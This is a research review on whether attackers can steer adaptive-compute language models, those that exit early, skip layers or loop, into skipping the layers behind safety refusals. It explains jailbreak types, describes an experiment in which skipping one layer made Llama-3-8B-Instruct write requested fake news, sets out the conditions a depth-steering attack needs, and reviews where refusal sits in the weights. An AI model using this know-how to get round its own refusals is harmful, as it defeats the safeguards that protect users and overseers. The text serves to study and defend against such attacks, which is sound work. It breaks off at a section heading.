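# Can attackers steer adaptive-compute language models into skipping their safety layers?

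## Layers, refusals and the claim under test

Most large language models are transformers, which pass every token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers in order. Adaptive-compute models save time and money by running a different amount of the model for different inputs or tokens. Early-exit models stop at an intermediate layer and read the prediction there. Layer-skipping models bypass chosen layers but still run later ones. In mixture-of-depths models, a block processes only some tokens of a sequence and the rest pass around it. Looped models apply one block of weights several times, so their depth is the number of loops. In each case, an exit rule or a small trained router can choose how much to run based on the input.

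Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests. If an adaptive model can skip layers that do part of the computation behind a refusal, the person who writes the prompt may be able to influence whether that computation happens. Judging how serious this is requires some knowledge of what layers do and how researchers count refusals.

### From layers to a token

At each position in the text, the model holds a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. Gaperon, the LLaMA-style model at the centre of *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers per position. Each layer works in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position by itself. Both steps add their result to the state that came in, as Lombardo, Trimigno and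 Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, set out:

state after the layer = state before it + attention update + feed-forward update

After the last layer, a readout rescales the state at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

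Every layer adds to a state of constant size, so a model still runs if an engineer removes a layer or attaches the readout halfway up, though its output may be worse. Lombardo and colleagues tracked the prediction through eight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, fitting a small correction at each layer so that the final readout could interpret the intermediate state. With that correction, the model's eventual token was already the leading candidate at about 20% of positions near the bottom of the stack, and at 35% about a fifth of the way up. Without it, the readout recovered almost nothing until the last layers. The middle layers, about 59% of the depth, served mostly to select among candidates that were already present. A model that exits early therefore uses a prediction that is only partly settled, and the decision to refuse could be among the unsettled parts.

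During prefill, a language model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, and during decoding it generates the answer one token at a time. The two phases share a store of intermediate results, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. In every layer, attention computes a key and a value for each token, and the model stores them. For each later token, attention compares that token's query with the stored keys and takes a weighted mixture of the stored values. Storing the keys and values avoids recomputing them at each step but takes memory, about 500 kilobytes per token for Llama-3.1-405B according to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026).

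This store complicates layer skipping, because a token that bypasses a layer entirely leaves no key or value there for later tokens to use. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) built a layer-skipping version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that computes and stores keys and values even where a token skips the rest of the layer. Without this step, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 66.64% to 0.83%. Shortcuts taken during prefill can also affect the whole answer, because every token of it draws on keys and values produced as the prompt, which the user writes, passed through the layers.

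### Refusals, jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, and developers then fine-tune it to behave as an assistant. They show it example conversations in which the right answer to a harmful request is a refusal. Often they go on to preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. In a common method, direct preference optimisation, training pushes down the quantity

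−log σ(β[r(better) − r(worse)]), where r(y) = log p(y) − log q(y)

Here p(y) is the probability the model gives the whole answer y, q(y) is the probability a frozen earlier copy of the model gives it, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Lowering the loss makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

This training contains no explicit rule about refusing. A refusal is a learned tendency to start and continue an answer in a certain way, and training can teach it quite indirectly. In *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained looped models on 73,907 preference pairs from a public safety dataset. Only 10,813 of those pairs had one safe answer and one unsafe answer; in 32,656, both were unsafe. The probability p also has to come from some readout, usually the last. For their standard preference-training baseline on Ouro, a family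 of looped models with four loops, Wang and colleagues applied the loss only at loop four. That objective doesn't directly reward a refusal at loop two, so any refusal there is a by-product of training at full depth, meaning with every layer or every trained loop running for every token.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) sorts jailbreaks into two groups. Token-level attacks search for strings of tokens that suppress refusals. Prompt-level attacks use readable text, written by people or by another language model, to reframe the request.

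Experiments produce too many answers for people to read comfortably, so researchers usually use a judge model to score them. Wang and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier, which takes the original harmful request and the answer, and outputs yes or no. Its instructions are not to count answers that are vague, very short or only discuss the harmful behaviour. Answers that contain warnings but still deliver the harm do count, as does faulty code that clearly attempts it. The unsafe-response rate is the share of harmful requests that a judge marks as answered harmfully. This share is called the attack success rate when the prompts have been altered to defeat refusals.

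Judges can mislabel a harmful answer as harmless when it opens with a refusal. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added a stock refusal sentence to the start of 282 answers with a ground-truth label of harmful, leaving the rest of each answer unchanged. WildGuard, the judge Li and Harris use for their main results, classed 67.38% of the unaltered answers as harmful. At least one of three refusal sentences changed its verdict from harmful to harmless for 37.72% of all 282 answers, compared with only 0.71% for three neutral sentences. A model that apologises and then helps can therefore look safer than it is. Comparing two settings of one model with the same judge removes some of this error, but only if both settings mix apology and help about equally often, and skipping layers could easily change how often the model does so.

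A judge can also make the opposite error and mark useless text as harmful. A model with too little computation may produce repetitive text that stays on topic and never refuses but would help nobody. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) dropped such answers before computing their safety scores. They discarded any answer in which more than 25% of the three-word sequences had already occurred or more than 2% of neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice. For one Ouro model running a single loop, only 98 of 260 answers to harmful prompts passed the filter, so an unfiltered score at that depth would have been based mostly on broken text.

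A low unsafe-response rate is also easy to get by refusing everything, which is why false refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests, have to enter the count. Azizi and colleagues combine the two in a refusal gap:

refusal gap = refusal rate on harmful prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts

After standard safety training, the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model, run for one loop, refused 98.3% of harmful prompts but also 86.5% of harmless ones, a gap of 0.118 between the two rates. The released model at full depth refused 88.7% and 15.0%, a gap of 0.737. A model that refuses nothing and a model that refuses everything both have a gap of zero, so the gap should be read alongside the unsafe-response rate.

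### What depth steering is

Depth steering means choosing an input that makes the model take a path through its layers on which it no longer refuses. The attacker controls only the input text and cannot change the weights, the exit rule or the router.

In one of Li and Harris's experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused to write a fake news report about a government disaster. When the experimenters made the model skip layer 21 while it processed the prompt, and changed nothing else, it began writing the report. This shows that skipping a layer can undo a refusal, but depth steering would also require the wording of the prompt to cause the skip, without direct intervention in the model.

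An ordinary jailbreak can work without the model skipping any layers. With all 32 layers running, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 3.77% of the plain requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, and to 9.00% of requests in human-written jailbreaks from the same source. Such a prompt works by changing what the layers compute. It will often work on an adaptive model too, and that model may happen to skip a few layers, but this isn't evidence that the prompt steered it into skipping them. Showing steering requires evidence that the model would have refused the same prompt at full depth.

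In a slowdown attack, the same kind of attacker also alters the input, but does so to make an adaptive model use more computation, which wastes the operator's money or delays the service. *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (2023) is an early demonstration in which altered text pushed language models past their early exits and removed much of the saving. Designers have since extended adaptive compute from small models to larger generative ones. The 2023 result is relevant to depth steering because it shows that an attacker can deliberately influence an exit rule through text.

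Sometimes the attacker does not control the depth. Azizi and colleagues consider an operator who lowers the loop count to save money, checks that quality holds up, and never repeats the safety tests. On the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model with extra reasoning training, going from four loops to two lowered maths accuracy from 0.775 to 0.692 and raised the unsafe-response rate from 0.038 to 0.205. Every user of that service gets the weaker model, whatever they type. The operator can find the problem by testing safety at the depth in use, but that test would not be enough against an attacker who can pick a different depth with each prompt.

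*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, in two model families, refusal behaviour sat mainly in the feed-forward parts, with layers 8 to 11 repeatedly standing out, and that small targeted changes there could alter it substantially. Making such changes requires access to the weights, and an attacker with that access can also switch layers off by hand, so they have little need to steer depth with a prompt. Depth steering is therefore mainly a concern for models that people reach through an interface someone else controls.

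### Four claims

The attack works only if four linked claims all hold for the same prompt on the same model.

1. The input affects which layers run.
2. Refusal depends on which layers run.
3. An attacker can find inputs that move the path the wrong way and keep the request intact.
4. The resulting answer is coherent and harmful.

In a model with an input-dependent router or exit rule, the input affects the path almost by definition. How far the path can move is still uncertain. An attacker could do little with a router that varies the path by only a layer or two, or one that reacts only to features the attacker cannot change without changing the request.

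Running fewer layers does not always make a model less safe. Li and Harris found that FlexiDepth, an existing layer-skipping model, gave unsafe answers to 41.67% of the harmful requests in the WildJailbreak test set, against 8.33% for the full-depth Llama model underneath it. Najmuldeen and Mousavi found the opposite pattern when they attacked a different early-exit model built on Llama 3. On HarmBench, their attack succeeded 28% of the time at full depth and 4% of the time at an exit after layer 15. An attacker would need to steer the model onto a particular kind of path through its layers, and on some models a shorter path might make the attack harder.

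Most of the difficulty is in finding inputs that work. Rewording a prompt to change the router's decision also changes the hidden states in every layer that does run, so the same edit may restore the refusal through those layers. The edit may also change what the prompt asks for. If the model answers because the prompt no longer asks for anything harmful, a judge that compares the answer with the original request should score the attack as a failure.

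Even if a prompt steers the model onto a path that avoids refusal, the answer may be too incoherent for the attacker to use. DiffSkip, another layer-skipping model in Li and Harris's comparison, fell into repetitive loops in 91.67% of its answers to WildJailbreak requests.

Direct measurements, most of them from October 2026, support the claim that refusal depends on which layers run. So far there is little evidence that attackers can find inputs that steer a model into skipping its safety layers. Najmuldeen and Mousavi fixed the exits in their attacks and left routing policies to future work. Li and Harris used a router to choose the path but did not search for prompts that would change its choice.

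## How a model decides how many layers to run

The first of the four claims is that the input affects which layers run. How much it does so varies widely between designs. Some let the operator fix the amount of computation, so the input affects only where the model uses it. In others, an ordinary change of task changes the average depth by ten layers. If a model always runs the prompt through every layer and skips layers only when generating the answer, an attacker can affect only the number of layers used for the answer.

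### Early exit

An early-exit model can read off a prediction partway up the stack, and it applies an exit rule at each such point. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (CALM), put the rule in a general form. After layer i, the model computes a confidence score c between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold λ:

if c ≥ λ, stop and use layer i's prediction; otherwise run layer i + 1

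The number of layers the model runs depends on both the operator and the input. The operator sets the threshold, and the score is computed from the hidden state, which depends on the input.

Researchers have tried several scores for deciding when to stop. A simple one is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. DeeBERT, from 2020, used entropy, −Σ p log p, which is high when the probability is spread over many options, and stopped once the entropy was low enough. PABEE, from the same year, stopped once enough successive exits gave the same answer. Both were versions of BERT, an older model that researchers used mostly to classify text. They made one exit decision per input, while CALM makes one for each token it generates.

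To see the rules at work, suppose an eight-layer model has to complete "The capital of Australia is", and its vocabulary has only three words. These are made-up numbers for its first five layers:

| Layer | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Top-two gap | Entropy (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
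| 4 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

With a gap threshold of 0.45, the model stops at layer 3 and writes "Sydney". With a threshold of 0.6, it continues to layer 5 and writes "Canberra". An entropy limit of 0.85 also gives "Sydney", as does a rule that stops after three exits in a row agree. All these rules measure how settled the prediction looks at one point in the stack, but it can still change two layers later. Depth steering is a concern for prompts where a middle layer strongly predicts a compliant first word that a later layer would have replaced with a refusal.

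CALM's second score is the cosine similarity between the hidden states before and after a layer, assuming that a state that has stopped changing needs no more layers. The score takes little compute, but its threshold is hard to set. In a comparison in *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024), all the useful thresholds were within 0.01 of each other. Raising the threshold from 0.986 to 0.995 increased next-word accuracy from 0.256 to 0.375 but cut the speedup from 1.50 times to almost nothing. The third score comes from a small linear classifier that Schuster and colleagues trained to predict whether the current layer's top token matches the final layer's.

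Schuster and colleagues tested the three scores on an eight-layer version of T5, an older text-generation model. The operator sets how far the output may differ from the full model's, and a statistical procedure converts that tolerance into a threshold. At a tolerance of 0.25 on news summaries, the top-two gap averaged 2.62 layers per token, the classifier 4.51 and the hidden-state test 7.97. For short answers to questions about a passage, the top-two gap averaged only 1.03.

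An early exit leaves the same gap in the stored keys and values as a skipped layer. If a token stops at layer 3, CALM copies its layer-3 state to the higher layers, which each compute their own keys and values from it. To test this, Schuster and colleagues used an oracle, an ideal exit rule that stops at the first layer whose top token matches the last layer's. With this rule, the model averaged 1.53 layers per token and scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, against 38.32 at full depth. When they copied the already computed keys and values instead of the state, the score fell to 23.02.

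They also found that an early mistake does more damage than a late one, because more of the text comes after it. So they added a threshold that relaxes as the answer gets longer. For token t of at most N:

threshold = 0.9λ + 0.1e^(−τt/N)

With λ = 0.8 and the paper's usual τ of 4, the threshold falls from 0.82 to 0.72. This decay is designed for text quality, but the higher starting threshold also makes early exits a little harder in the first few words, where a refusal normally begins.

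T5 has separate stacks of layers for the input and the output. CALM always runs the full input stack and exits early only in the output stack, so an attacker could reduce the number of layers run on the answer but not on the prompt. Most current chat models use one stack for both, so their designers have to choose where exits apply. *An Efficient Inference Framework for Early-exit Large Language Models* (2024) describes using the same three scores to decide when to stop while the model generates a token, which also limits exits to the answer.

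### Layer skipping

Glavas, Chataoui and colleagues (2024) compared layer skipping with early exit and found that a pretrained model tolerated skipping far better.

FlexiDepth, the model whose unsafe answers came up earlier, is the work of Luo, Wang and Yan (2025), in *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs*. They put a router on each of the upper 16 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. That allows 65,536 different paths per token, against 32 for a model that can exit after any of its 32 layers, though a trained router may use only a small part of them. The router takes the token's hidden state and produces a score g between 0 and 1, which the model compares with a fixed threshold τ:

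if g > τ: new state = old state + attention update + g × feed-forward update

if g ≤ τ: new state = old state + (1 − g) × adapter output

The adapter is a much narrower feed-forward network that partly makes up for the skipped layer. Without an adapter, the model kept only 28.1% of its benchmark performance. Skipped layers still compute keys and values for later tokens.

Luo and colleagues froze Llama's weights and trained only the routers and adapters. The training loss adds a penalty to the usual next-token loss:

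total loss = next-token loss + α × average over tokens of (sum of g over layers)²

Squaring the sum makes the penalty steepest for tokens that use many layers. The developer chooses α before training. With α at 0.001, the model skipped about six layers on average across six benchmarks. Doubling α raised the average to 8.31 and cut GSM8K accuracy from 0.657 to 0.528. *AVERT* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can set the model to a particular depth after training. The input then determines how many layers run.

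The input strongly affects how many layers run. When Luo and colleagues asked FlexiDepth to repeat a list of numbers, it used 20.09 layers per output token on average. Multiplying the numbers took 23.90, summarising a news paragraph 28.65 and continuing the paragraph 30.27. So a user can shift the average by about ten layers by asking for something different. An attacker has a harder job, because they have to lower the average without changing what they request, and a lower average doesn't mean the model skips the layers that matter for a refusal. The effect also depends on the base model. On Qwen-2.5-3B, the same method skipped fewer than two layers on average on every benchmark, which leaves an attacker little room to change the number of layers used.

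FlexiDepth skips layers both when processing the prompt and when generating the answer. Li and Harris restored the skipped computation in each phase separately and found that restoring it for the prompt reduced unsafe answers more consistently than restoring it for the answer. Because attackers write the prompt, FlexiDepth is the more exposed of the two designs described so far.

*DiffSkip* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025), a second system from the same group, skips only feed-forward networks and always runs attention. Its router estimates whether a feed-forward network is worth running from the difference between attention's input and output, which closely tracks the change that network would make. DiffSkip also covers only the upper half of the layers, and it too skips in both phases. Depth again varies with the task. On copying, most of the routed feed-forward networks processed fewer than 20%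 of tokens, while on summarising nearly all of them processed over 60%.

DiffSkip's training weights each token's penalty by the inverse of its perplexity, a measure of how surprising the token is, so predictable tokens are pushed to skip more layers. The later words of a stock refusal are very predictable and would probably run through few layers. The first word, where the model either refuses or starts to help, is less predictable. An attacker would have to make the model skip layers on that word or on the prompt it depends on.

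Router-Tuning, which some papers call MindSkip, makes a coarser choice. Luo and colleagues describe its router as deciding for the whole sequence whether to run or skip a layer. Li and Harris tested variants that skip whole layers, only attention or only the feed-forward part. A decision for the whole sequence covers the prompt as well as the answer. Other designs also choose one path per input:

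- *FiRST* (2024) puts a router before every layer. According to Zheng and colleagues, it picks the layers from the prompt and keeps that choice for every token of the answer.
- *LayerRoute* (2026) averages the hidden states of all tokens entering a layer, turns the average into a score between 0 and 1 with a linear function followed by a sigmoid, and skips the layer if the score is 0.5 or less.
- *VALSE* (2026) computes one difficulty score from the first few layers and uses it to choose which layers to keep.

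When each routing decision applies to the whole input, text that has nothing to do with the request can still affect which layers process the request. However, an attacker can't make the model skip a layer for only one word. *Dr.LLM* (2025) lets its routers repeat a layer as well as run or skip it, so an input can make the path longer or shorter.

AVERT, the system Zheng and colleagues built, gives the input much less influence over how many layers run. The operator sets a budget for each request, such as 0.6, and the model tries to run 60% of its layers on average over the answer. The input still affects how that computation is divided among tokens. Training penalises the distance between a request's average and its budget, not each token's, so in a 32-layer model, one token can use 12 layers and another 20 and together meet a budget of 0.5. At any given budget, the average error was at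 most 1.15 percentage points. AVERT also runs the prompt and the first two decoding positions at full depth, so an attacker could only cause layers to be skipped once the answer was under way, and by then a model that was going to refuse has usually begun to.

A low budget also makes answers much less accurate. At a budget of 0.4, AVERT on LLaMA-3.1-8B solved 2.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 42.8% for the fine-tuned model at full depth. An attacker who lowered the budget that far might avoid the refusal but still get nothing useful.

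### Mixture-of-depths

In the designs above, a token's own state or request determines its path. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) instead makes tokens compete for a fixed number of places, k, in each routed layer. A router scores every token in the sequence, and only the k highest-scoring ones go through the layer. The operator or developer therefore knows the total compute in advance, but the input determines which tokens get the places.

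Suppose four tokens score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and k is 2, so the third token skips the layer. If an edit elsewhere in the sentence lowers the second token's score to 0.3, the layer processes the third token instead, even though that token's score is still 0.4. Added text could in principle also push a token out of a layer without changing that token's score. *Attention Is All You Need For Mixture-of-Depths Routing* (2024) makes a token's routing depend more directly on other tokens, because it replaces the trained router with a score based on the attention between tokens.

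The fixed total limits what an attacker can do, because no prompt can make such a layer process fewer than k tokens, and pushing one token out lets another in. Ranking tokens against each other works best on a prompt, where all the tokens are present at once. During decoding, the later tokens don't exist yet, so the model needs another way to decide whether the layer should process the current token. Zheng and colleagues accordingly describe the cap as a limit that applies in training.

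Some systems also rank a user's tokens against those from other people's requests. GateSkip, one of the methods Zheng and colleagues compared with AVERT, ranks all the tokens that the server is generating in a batch and runs a layer only for the top fraction. The number of layers run for a user's tokens then depends partly on who else is using the service at that moment. That would make an attack less reliable and a safety test harder to repeat.

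### Looped models

Ouro, the looped family from the previous section, comes from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. Each of its four loops ends with a state from which the model could predict a token. Beside the readout sits an exit gate, a linear function of the state followed by a sigmoid. After loop t it gives a probability λ(t) of stopping there, assuming the model hasn't stopped already. The chance of having stopped by loop n is

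1 − (1 − λ(1)) × (1 − λ(2)) × … × (1 − λ(n))

and the model stops at the first loop where this reaches a threshold q. The last loop always counts as 1.

If the gate gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 after the first three loops, the running totals are 0.10, 0.46 and 0.78. A threshold q of 0.4 stops the model at loop two, 0.5 stops it at loop three, and 0.9 makes it run all four. The operator sets q and the input determines the gate's values, so both again affect the depth, which can only be one, two, three or four loops. Operators can also ignore the gate and fix the number of loops, as in the cost-cutting case that Azizi and colleagues considered, and then the input has no effect on depth.

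The gate's training matters here, because it determines what the gate responds to. If a model learns its gate from next-token loss alone, it tends to end up always using the last loop. Later loops predict better, so they get more weight, so they improve further. Zhu and colleagues counter this with a bonus for spreading probability over the loops. They then freeze the language model and train the gate alone, using a target for how strongly it should continue:

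target = σ(50 × (improvement − 0.005))

"Improvement" is how much the latest loop reduced the next-token loss, with a minimum of zero, and σ is the sigmoid. If a loop lowers the loss by 0.1, the target is 0.99. If it brings no improvement, the target is 0.44, so even then the gate learns to favour stopping only slightly. The target does not measure refusals. The gate learns to predict whether another loop would help with the next token, so it will respond to safety only as far as the training text links safety to that benefit.

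Zhu and colleagues define Ouro's gate at every position in a sequence, including the prompt, and say they want the number of loops to vary by token. The gate could therefore shorten the processing of both the prompt and the answer. Whether it does depends on how the operator implements it.

*T-LoopFormer* (2026) uses a router to set the number of loops for each token, based on the token's state before the first loop. Once a token stops looping, it can't resume. An attacker would have to affect that initial state, since nothing the model computes in later loops can change the decision.

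Huginn, an earlier looped model by Geiping and colleagues, also repeats a block to get more computation without more weights. The operator normally chooses the number of repetitions for a run, so changing the prompt alone does not change the depth. For the prompt to affect depth, Huginn would need an additional exit rule that depends on the input.

### Drafting with the shallow layers

Early exits can also save time while the full model still determines the output. LayerSkip, a 2024 system, does this through self-speculative decoding. The first few layers quickly draft several tokens in sequence. The full model then checks all of them in a single parallel pass, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. The system keeps the draft up to the first token the full model rejects, replaces that token with the full model's own, and starts drafting again from there.

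If the model always picks its most likely token, the check is simple: a drafted token survives only if the full model would have picked it too. The output is therefore identical to the full model's. When the model samples its tokens at random, exact verification needs a little more care. Let q(x) be the draft's probability for token x and p(x) the full model's. The model accepts a drafted x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), and after a rejection it samples from the part of p that the draft under-represented. The two routes to x add up to

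min(p(x), q(x)) + [p(x) − min(p(x), q(x))] = p(x)

Suppose the full model would begin with a refusal 90% of the time and with a compliant word 10% of the time. For the shallow layers that produce the draft, those figures are 20% and 80%. The check accepts a drafted compliant word with probability 0.1/0.8, or one time in eight, so the output begins with a compliant word 10% of the time, the same as at full depth.

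An attacker who steered the drafting layers into dropping every refusal would only slow the service, because the full model would reject most of the drafts. This guarantee holds only if the check is exact, so an operator loses it by accepting drafts that are merely close to the full model's choice. Turning the check off leaves plain early exit. When Luo and colleagues ran LayerSkip's early exit on Llama-3-8B-Instruct without verification, skipping the last four layers reduced GSM8K accuracy from 0.679 to 0.004.

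### How much the shortcuts still save

Attackers can steer depth only in a model that skips layers, and early exit seems to save very little computation in standard recent models. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (March 2026) estimated the most it could save. They ran every layer for each token, compared each layer's scores for the whole vocabulary with the last layer's, and exited at the first layer whose scores were similar enough. No real system could do this, because it would need the last layer's scores before deciding where to exit. They then looked for the similarity threshold that skipped the most computation while losing at most about five percentage points of accuracy.

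| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU (general knowledge) | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Wei and colleagues think newer training methods leave fewer redundant layers. Larger models were better suited to early exit in most of their comparisons, and instruction tuning made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model less suited to it. If instruction tuning has the same effect on other models, chat models, which are trained to refuse harmful requests, are less suited to early exit than the base models they come from.

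Models may be able to exit earlier than these figures suggest. The test requires an intermediate layer's scores for the whole vocabulary to resemble the last layer's, whereas CALM's oracle required only the same top token. Wei and colleagues also applied the final readout directly to intermediate states, without the fitted correction that let Lombardo and colleagues see the eventual token much earlier. Training for early exit does help. Llama-3-8B's score on Wei and colleagues' measure of suitability for early exit rose from 0.46 to 0.54 in its LayerSkip version. The results are good evidence against adding exits to an ordinary model without retraining, but much weaker evidence about models built for adaptive compute.

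Skipping layers doesn't reliably save time in those models. FlexiDepth runs fewer operations than the original Llama, but it processed 5.46 batches a second on GSM8K, compared with Llama's 5.53, and 7.78 on CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, compared with 8.29. Servers handle many requests at once, and at any layer some tokens need the full computation and others the adapter, so the hardware has to load both. Luo and colleagues report that DiffSkip has the same problem during decoding, though it speeds up prefill. AVERT cut the time per output token by 4.3% to 21.2%, but only compared with running requests with different budgets in separate, half-empty batches.

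An operator who wants cheaper answers therefore has limited reason to choose token-level skipping today. That makes wide use less likely, but any particular company could still be using it. The weights for FlexiDepth, DiffSkip and Ouro are public, so anyone can put one of these models online.

Ouro has the strongest practical case of the three because it is useful even without skipping any computation. Zhu and colleagues report that the 1.4- and 2.6-billion-parameter versions match ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. Someone might well adopt one to save memory, and could then lower the loop count to cut running costs.

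## Whether refusal sits in particular layers

The second claim behind depth steering is that refusal depends on which layers run. Researchers often call certain layers "safety layers", as if a model refuses when those run and complies when they don't. But the phrase can mean three different things:

- *Storage layers* have weights that produce refusals because of safety training. Copying those weights into a model without safety training makes it refuse more.
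- *Detection layers* are where the hidden state reveals whether a request is harmful. Researchers find them by comparing states or by training a small classifier, called a probe, on them.
- *Required layers* have to run for a refusal to come out.

Depth steering can only work by skipping required layers, but most studies have looked for storage or detection.

A made-up model with four layers shows how a model can represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Its state has two numbers, h for harmfulness and r for refusal. Both start at 0, and the model refuses if r is at least 1 after the last layer.

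| Layer | Effect on a harmful request | Storage? | Detection? | Required by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets h to 1, as it did before safety training | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Adds h to r, which it learned in safety training | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Adds h to r, which it learned in safety training | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Works on grammar | No | Yes | No |

When every layer runs, r ends at 2. Skipping layer 2 leaves r at 1, so the model still refuses, even though copying only layer 2 into the version without safety training would make that version refuse. Skipping both layers 2 and 3 leaves r at 0, so the model no longer refuses. Layer 1 learned nothing from safety training, but if it is skipped, h stays at 0 and the model never refuses. A probe could identify every harmful request after layer 4, yet skipping that layer changes nothing.

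Adaptive models often skip several layers at once, so a layer that looks dispensable when tested alone may still matter.

### Which weights carry refusals

*Localizing Safety Alignment*, an August 2026 study by Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, is the most direct search for layers that store refusal. It used two pairs of models, one built on Qwen2 (28 layers) and one on Llama 3.1 (32 layers). Each pair had a safety-trained model and a base model with the same architecture. The researchers copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the base model and counted refusals. They used only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the base model originally answered, up to 30 from each of three benchmarks.

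Copying feed-forward (MLP) weights caused far more refusals than copying attention weights. In a larger test on the Qwen pair, copying all the feed-forward weights made the base model refuse 61 of 100 harmful prompts, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse 8. With the feed-forward weights copied, the model also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts chosen to trigger false refusals.

The researchers then copied feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, using a greedy search that added the block that helped most at each step. The search picked layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) first for all six combinations of model pair and benchmark.

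That result is weaker than it sounds. On one benchmark, no single block restored any refusals in the Llama pair, and five of the seven blocks tied in the Qwen pair, so a tie-break based on other kinds of safe answer decided two of the six searches. In the Llama pair, layers 8 to 11 alone restored at most 2 refusals out of 30. In the larger Qwen test they restored 13 out of 100, compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23. The models sampled their answers at random, so a gap that small could be due to chance.

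Copying half the network at a time, including attention, gave opposite results in the two pairs. In the Qwen pair, the upper half restored 44 refusals out of 100 and the lower half restored 24. In the Llama pair, the lower half restored 18 out of 30 on one benchmark and 10 out of 30 on another, while the upper half restored none on either.

Zong and colleagues also found that the blocks' effects don't simply add up. On one benchmark in the Llama pair, six blocks restored 8 refusals, and adding a seventh cut that to 4. More importantly for depth steering, the experiment adds layers to a model that complies and never removes any from one that refuses. This can identify layers like 2 and 3 in the made-up model, but can't show whether a refusal would survive without them.

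In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) examined both where models detect malicious prompts and where they store refusal behavior. They first compared the hidden states of pairs of prompts at each layer. The hidden states of two harmless prompts stayed fairly similar, while those of a harmless and a malicious prompt began to diverge in the middle layers. This gap did not appear in the base versions of three of the four models, and the fourth had no public base version to compare.

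To find the edges of the region, they scaled up the weights of a range of layers and counted refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Extending the range to include a layer that matters for safety should raise that count, while including an irrelevant layer should dilute the effect. Baek's seminar slides on the paper list the ranges as layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 6 to 11 in Gemma-2B and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini. Freezing these layers during later fine-tuning preserved much more of the models' safety than ordinary fine-tuning did, which suggests that the layers store some of it. Baek also points out that the study used few models and a private dataset of only 721 items.

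### Where harmfulness becomes readable

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports the same divergence in the middle layers and concludes that lower layers can't identify malicious content. Liu, He and colleagues got a very different result in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* when they trained a small probe on the last token's state at every layer. In Qwen3-4B, the probe did poorly on the initial word embeddings but could separate harmful from harmless prompts after the first layer.

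Both results can be true, because cosine similarity compares whole states, while a probe can learn to use one small part. Suppose two states share a component of length 10, and the harmful one has an extra component of length 1 at right angles to it. Their cosine similarity is 10/√101, or about 0.995, so by that measure they are almost identical. A probe that reads only the extra component can still separate them perfectly.

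A probe may also be detecting something other than harmfulness. Liu and colleagues trained their probes on 1,000 prompts derived from explicit images and 1,000 descriptions of home scenes. They matched the structure of the two sets, but a probe could still often tell them apart by vocabulary alone. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a post about an open family of models, warns that good scores on familiar data can reflect such surface cues. Liu and colleagues also say that their probes don't show that a model uses the information when it writes its answer.

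The layers where probes can detect harmfulness also depend on the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes still detected a harmful request in early layers when text was added before it, but often missed it in deep layers. Text added after the request mostly disrupted detection in the middle layers. No layer was reliable for every kind of alteration.

### The refusal direction

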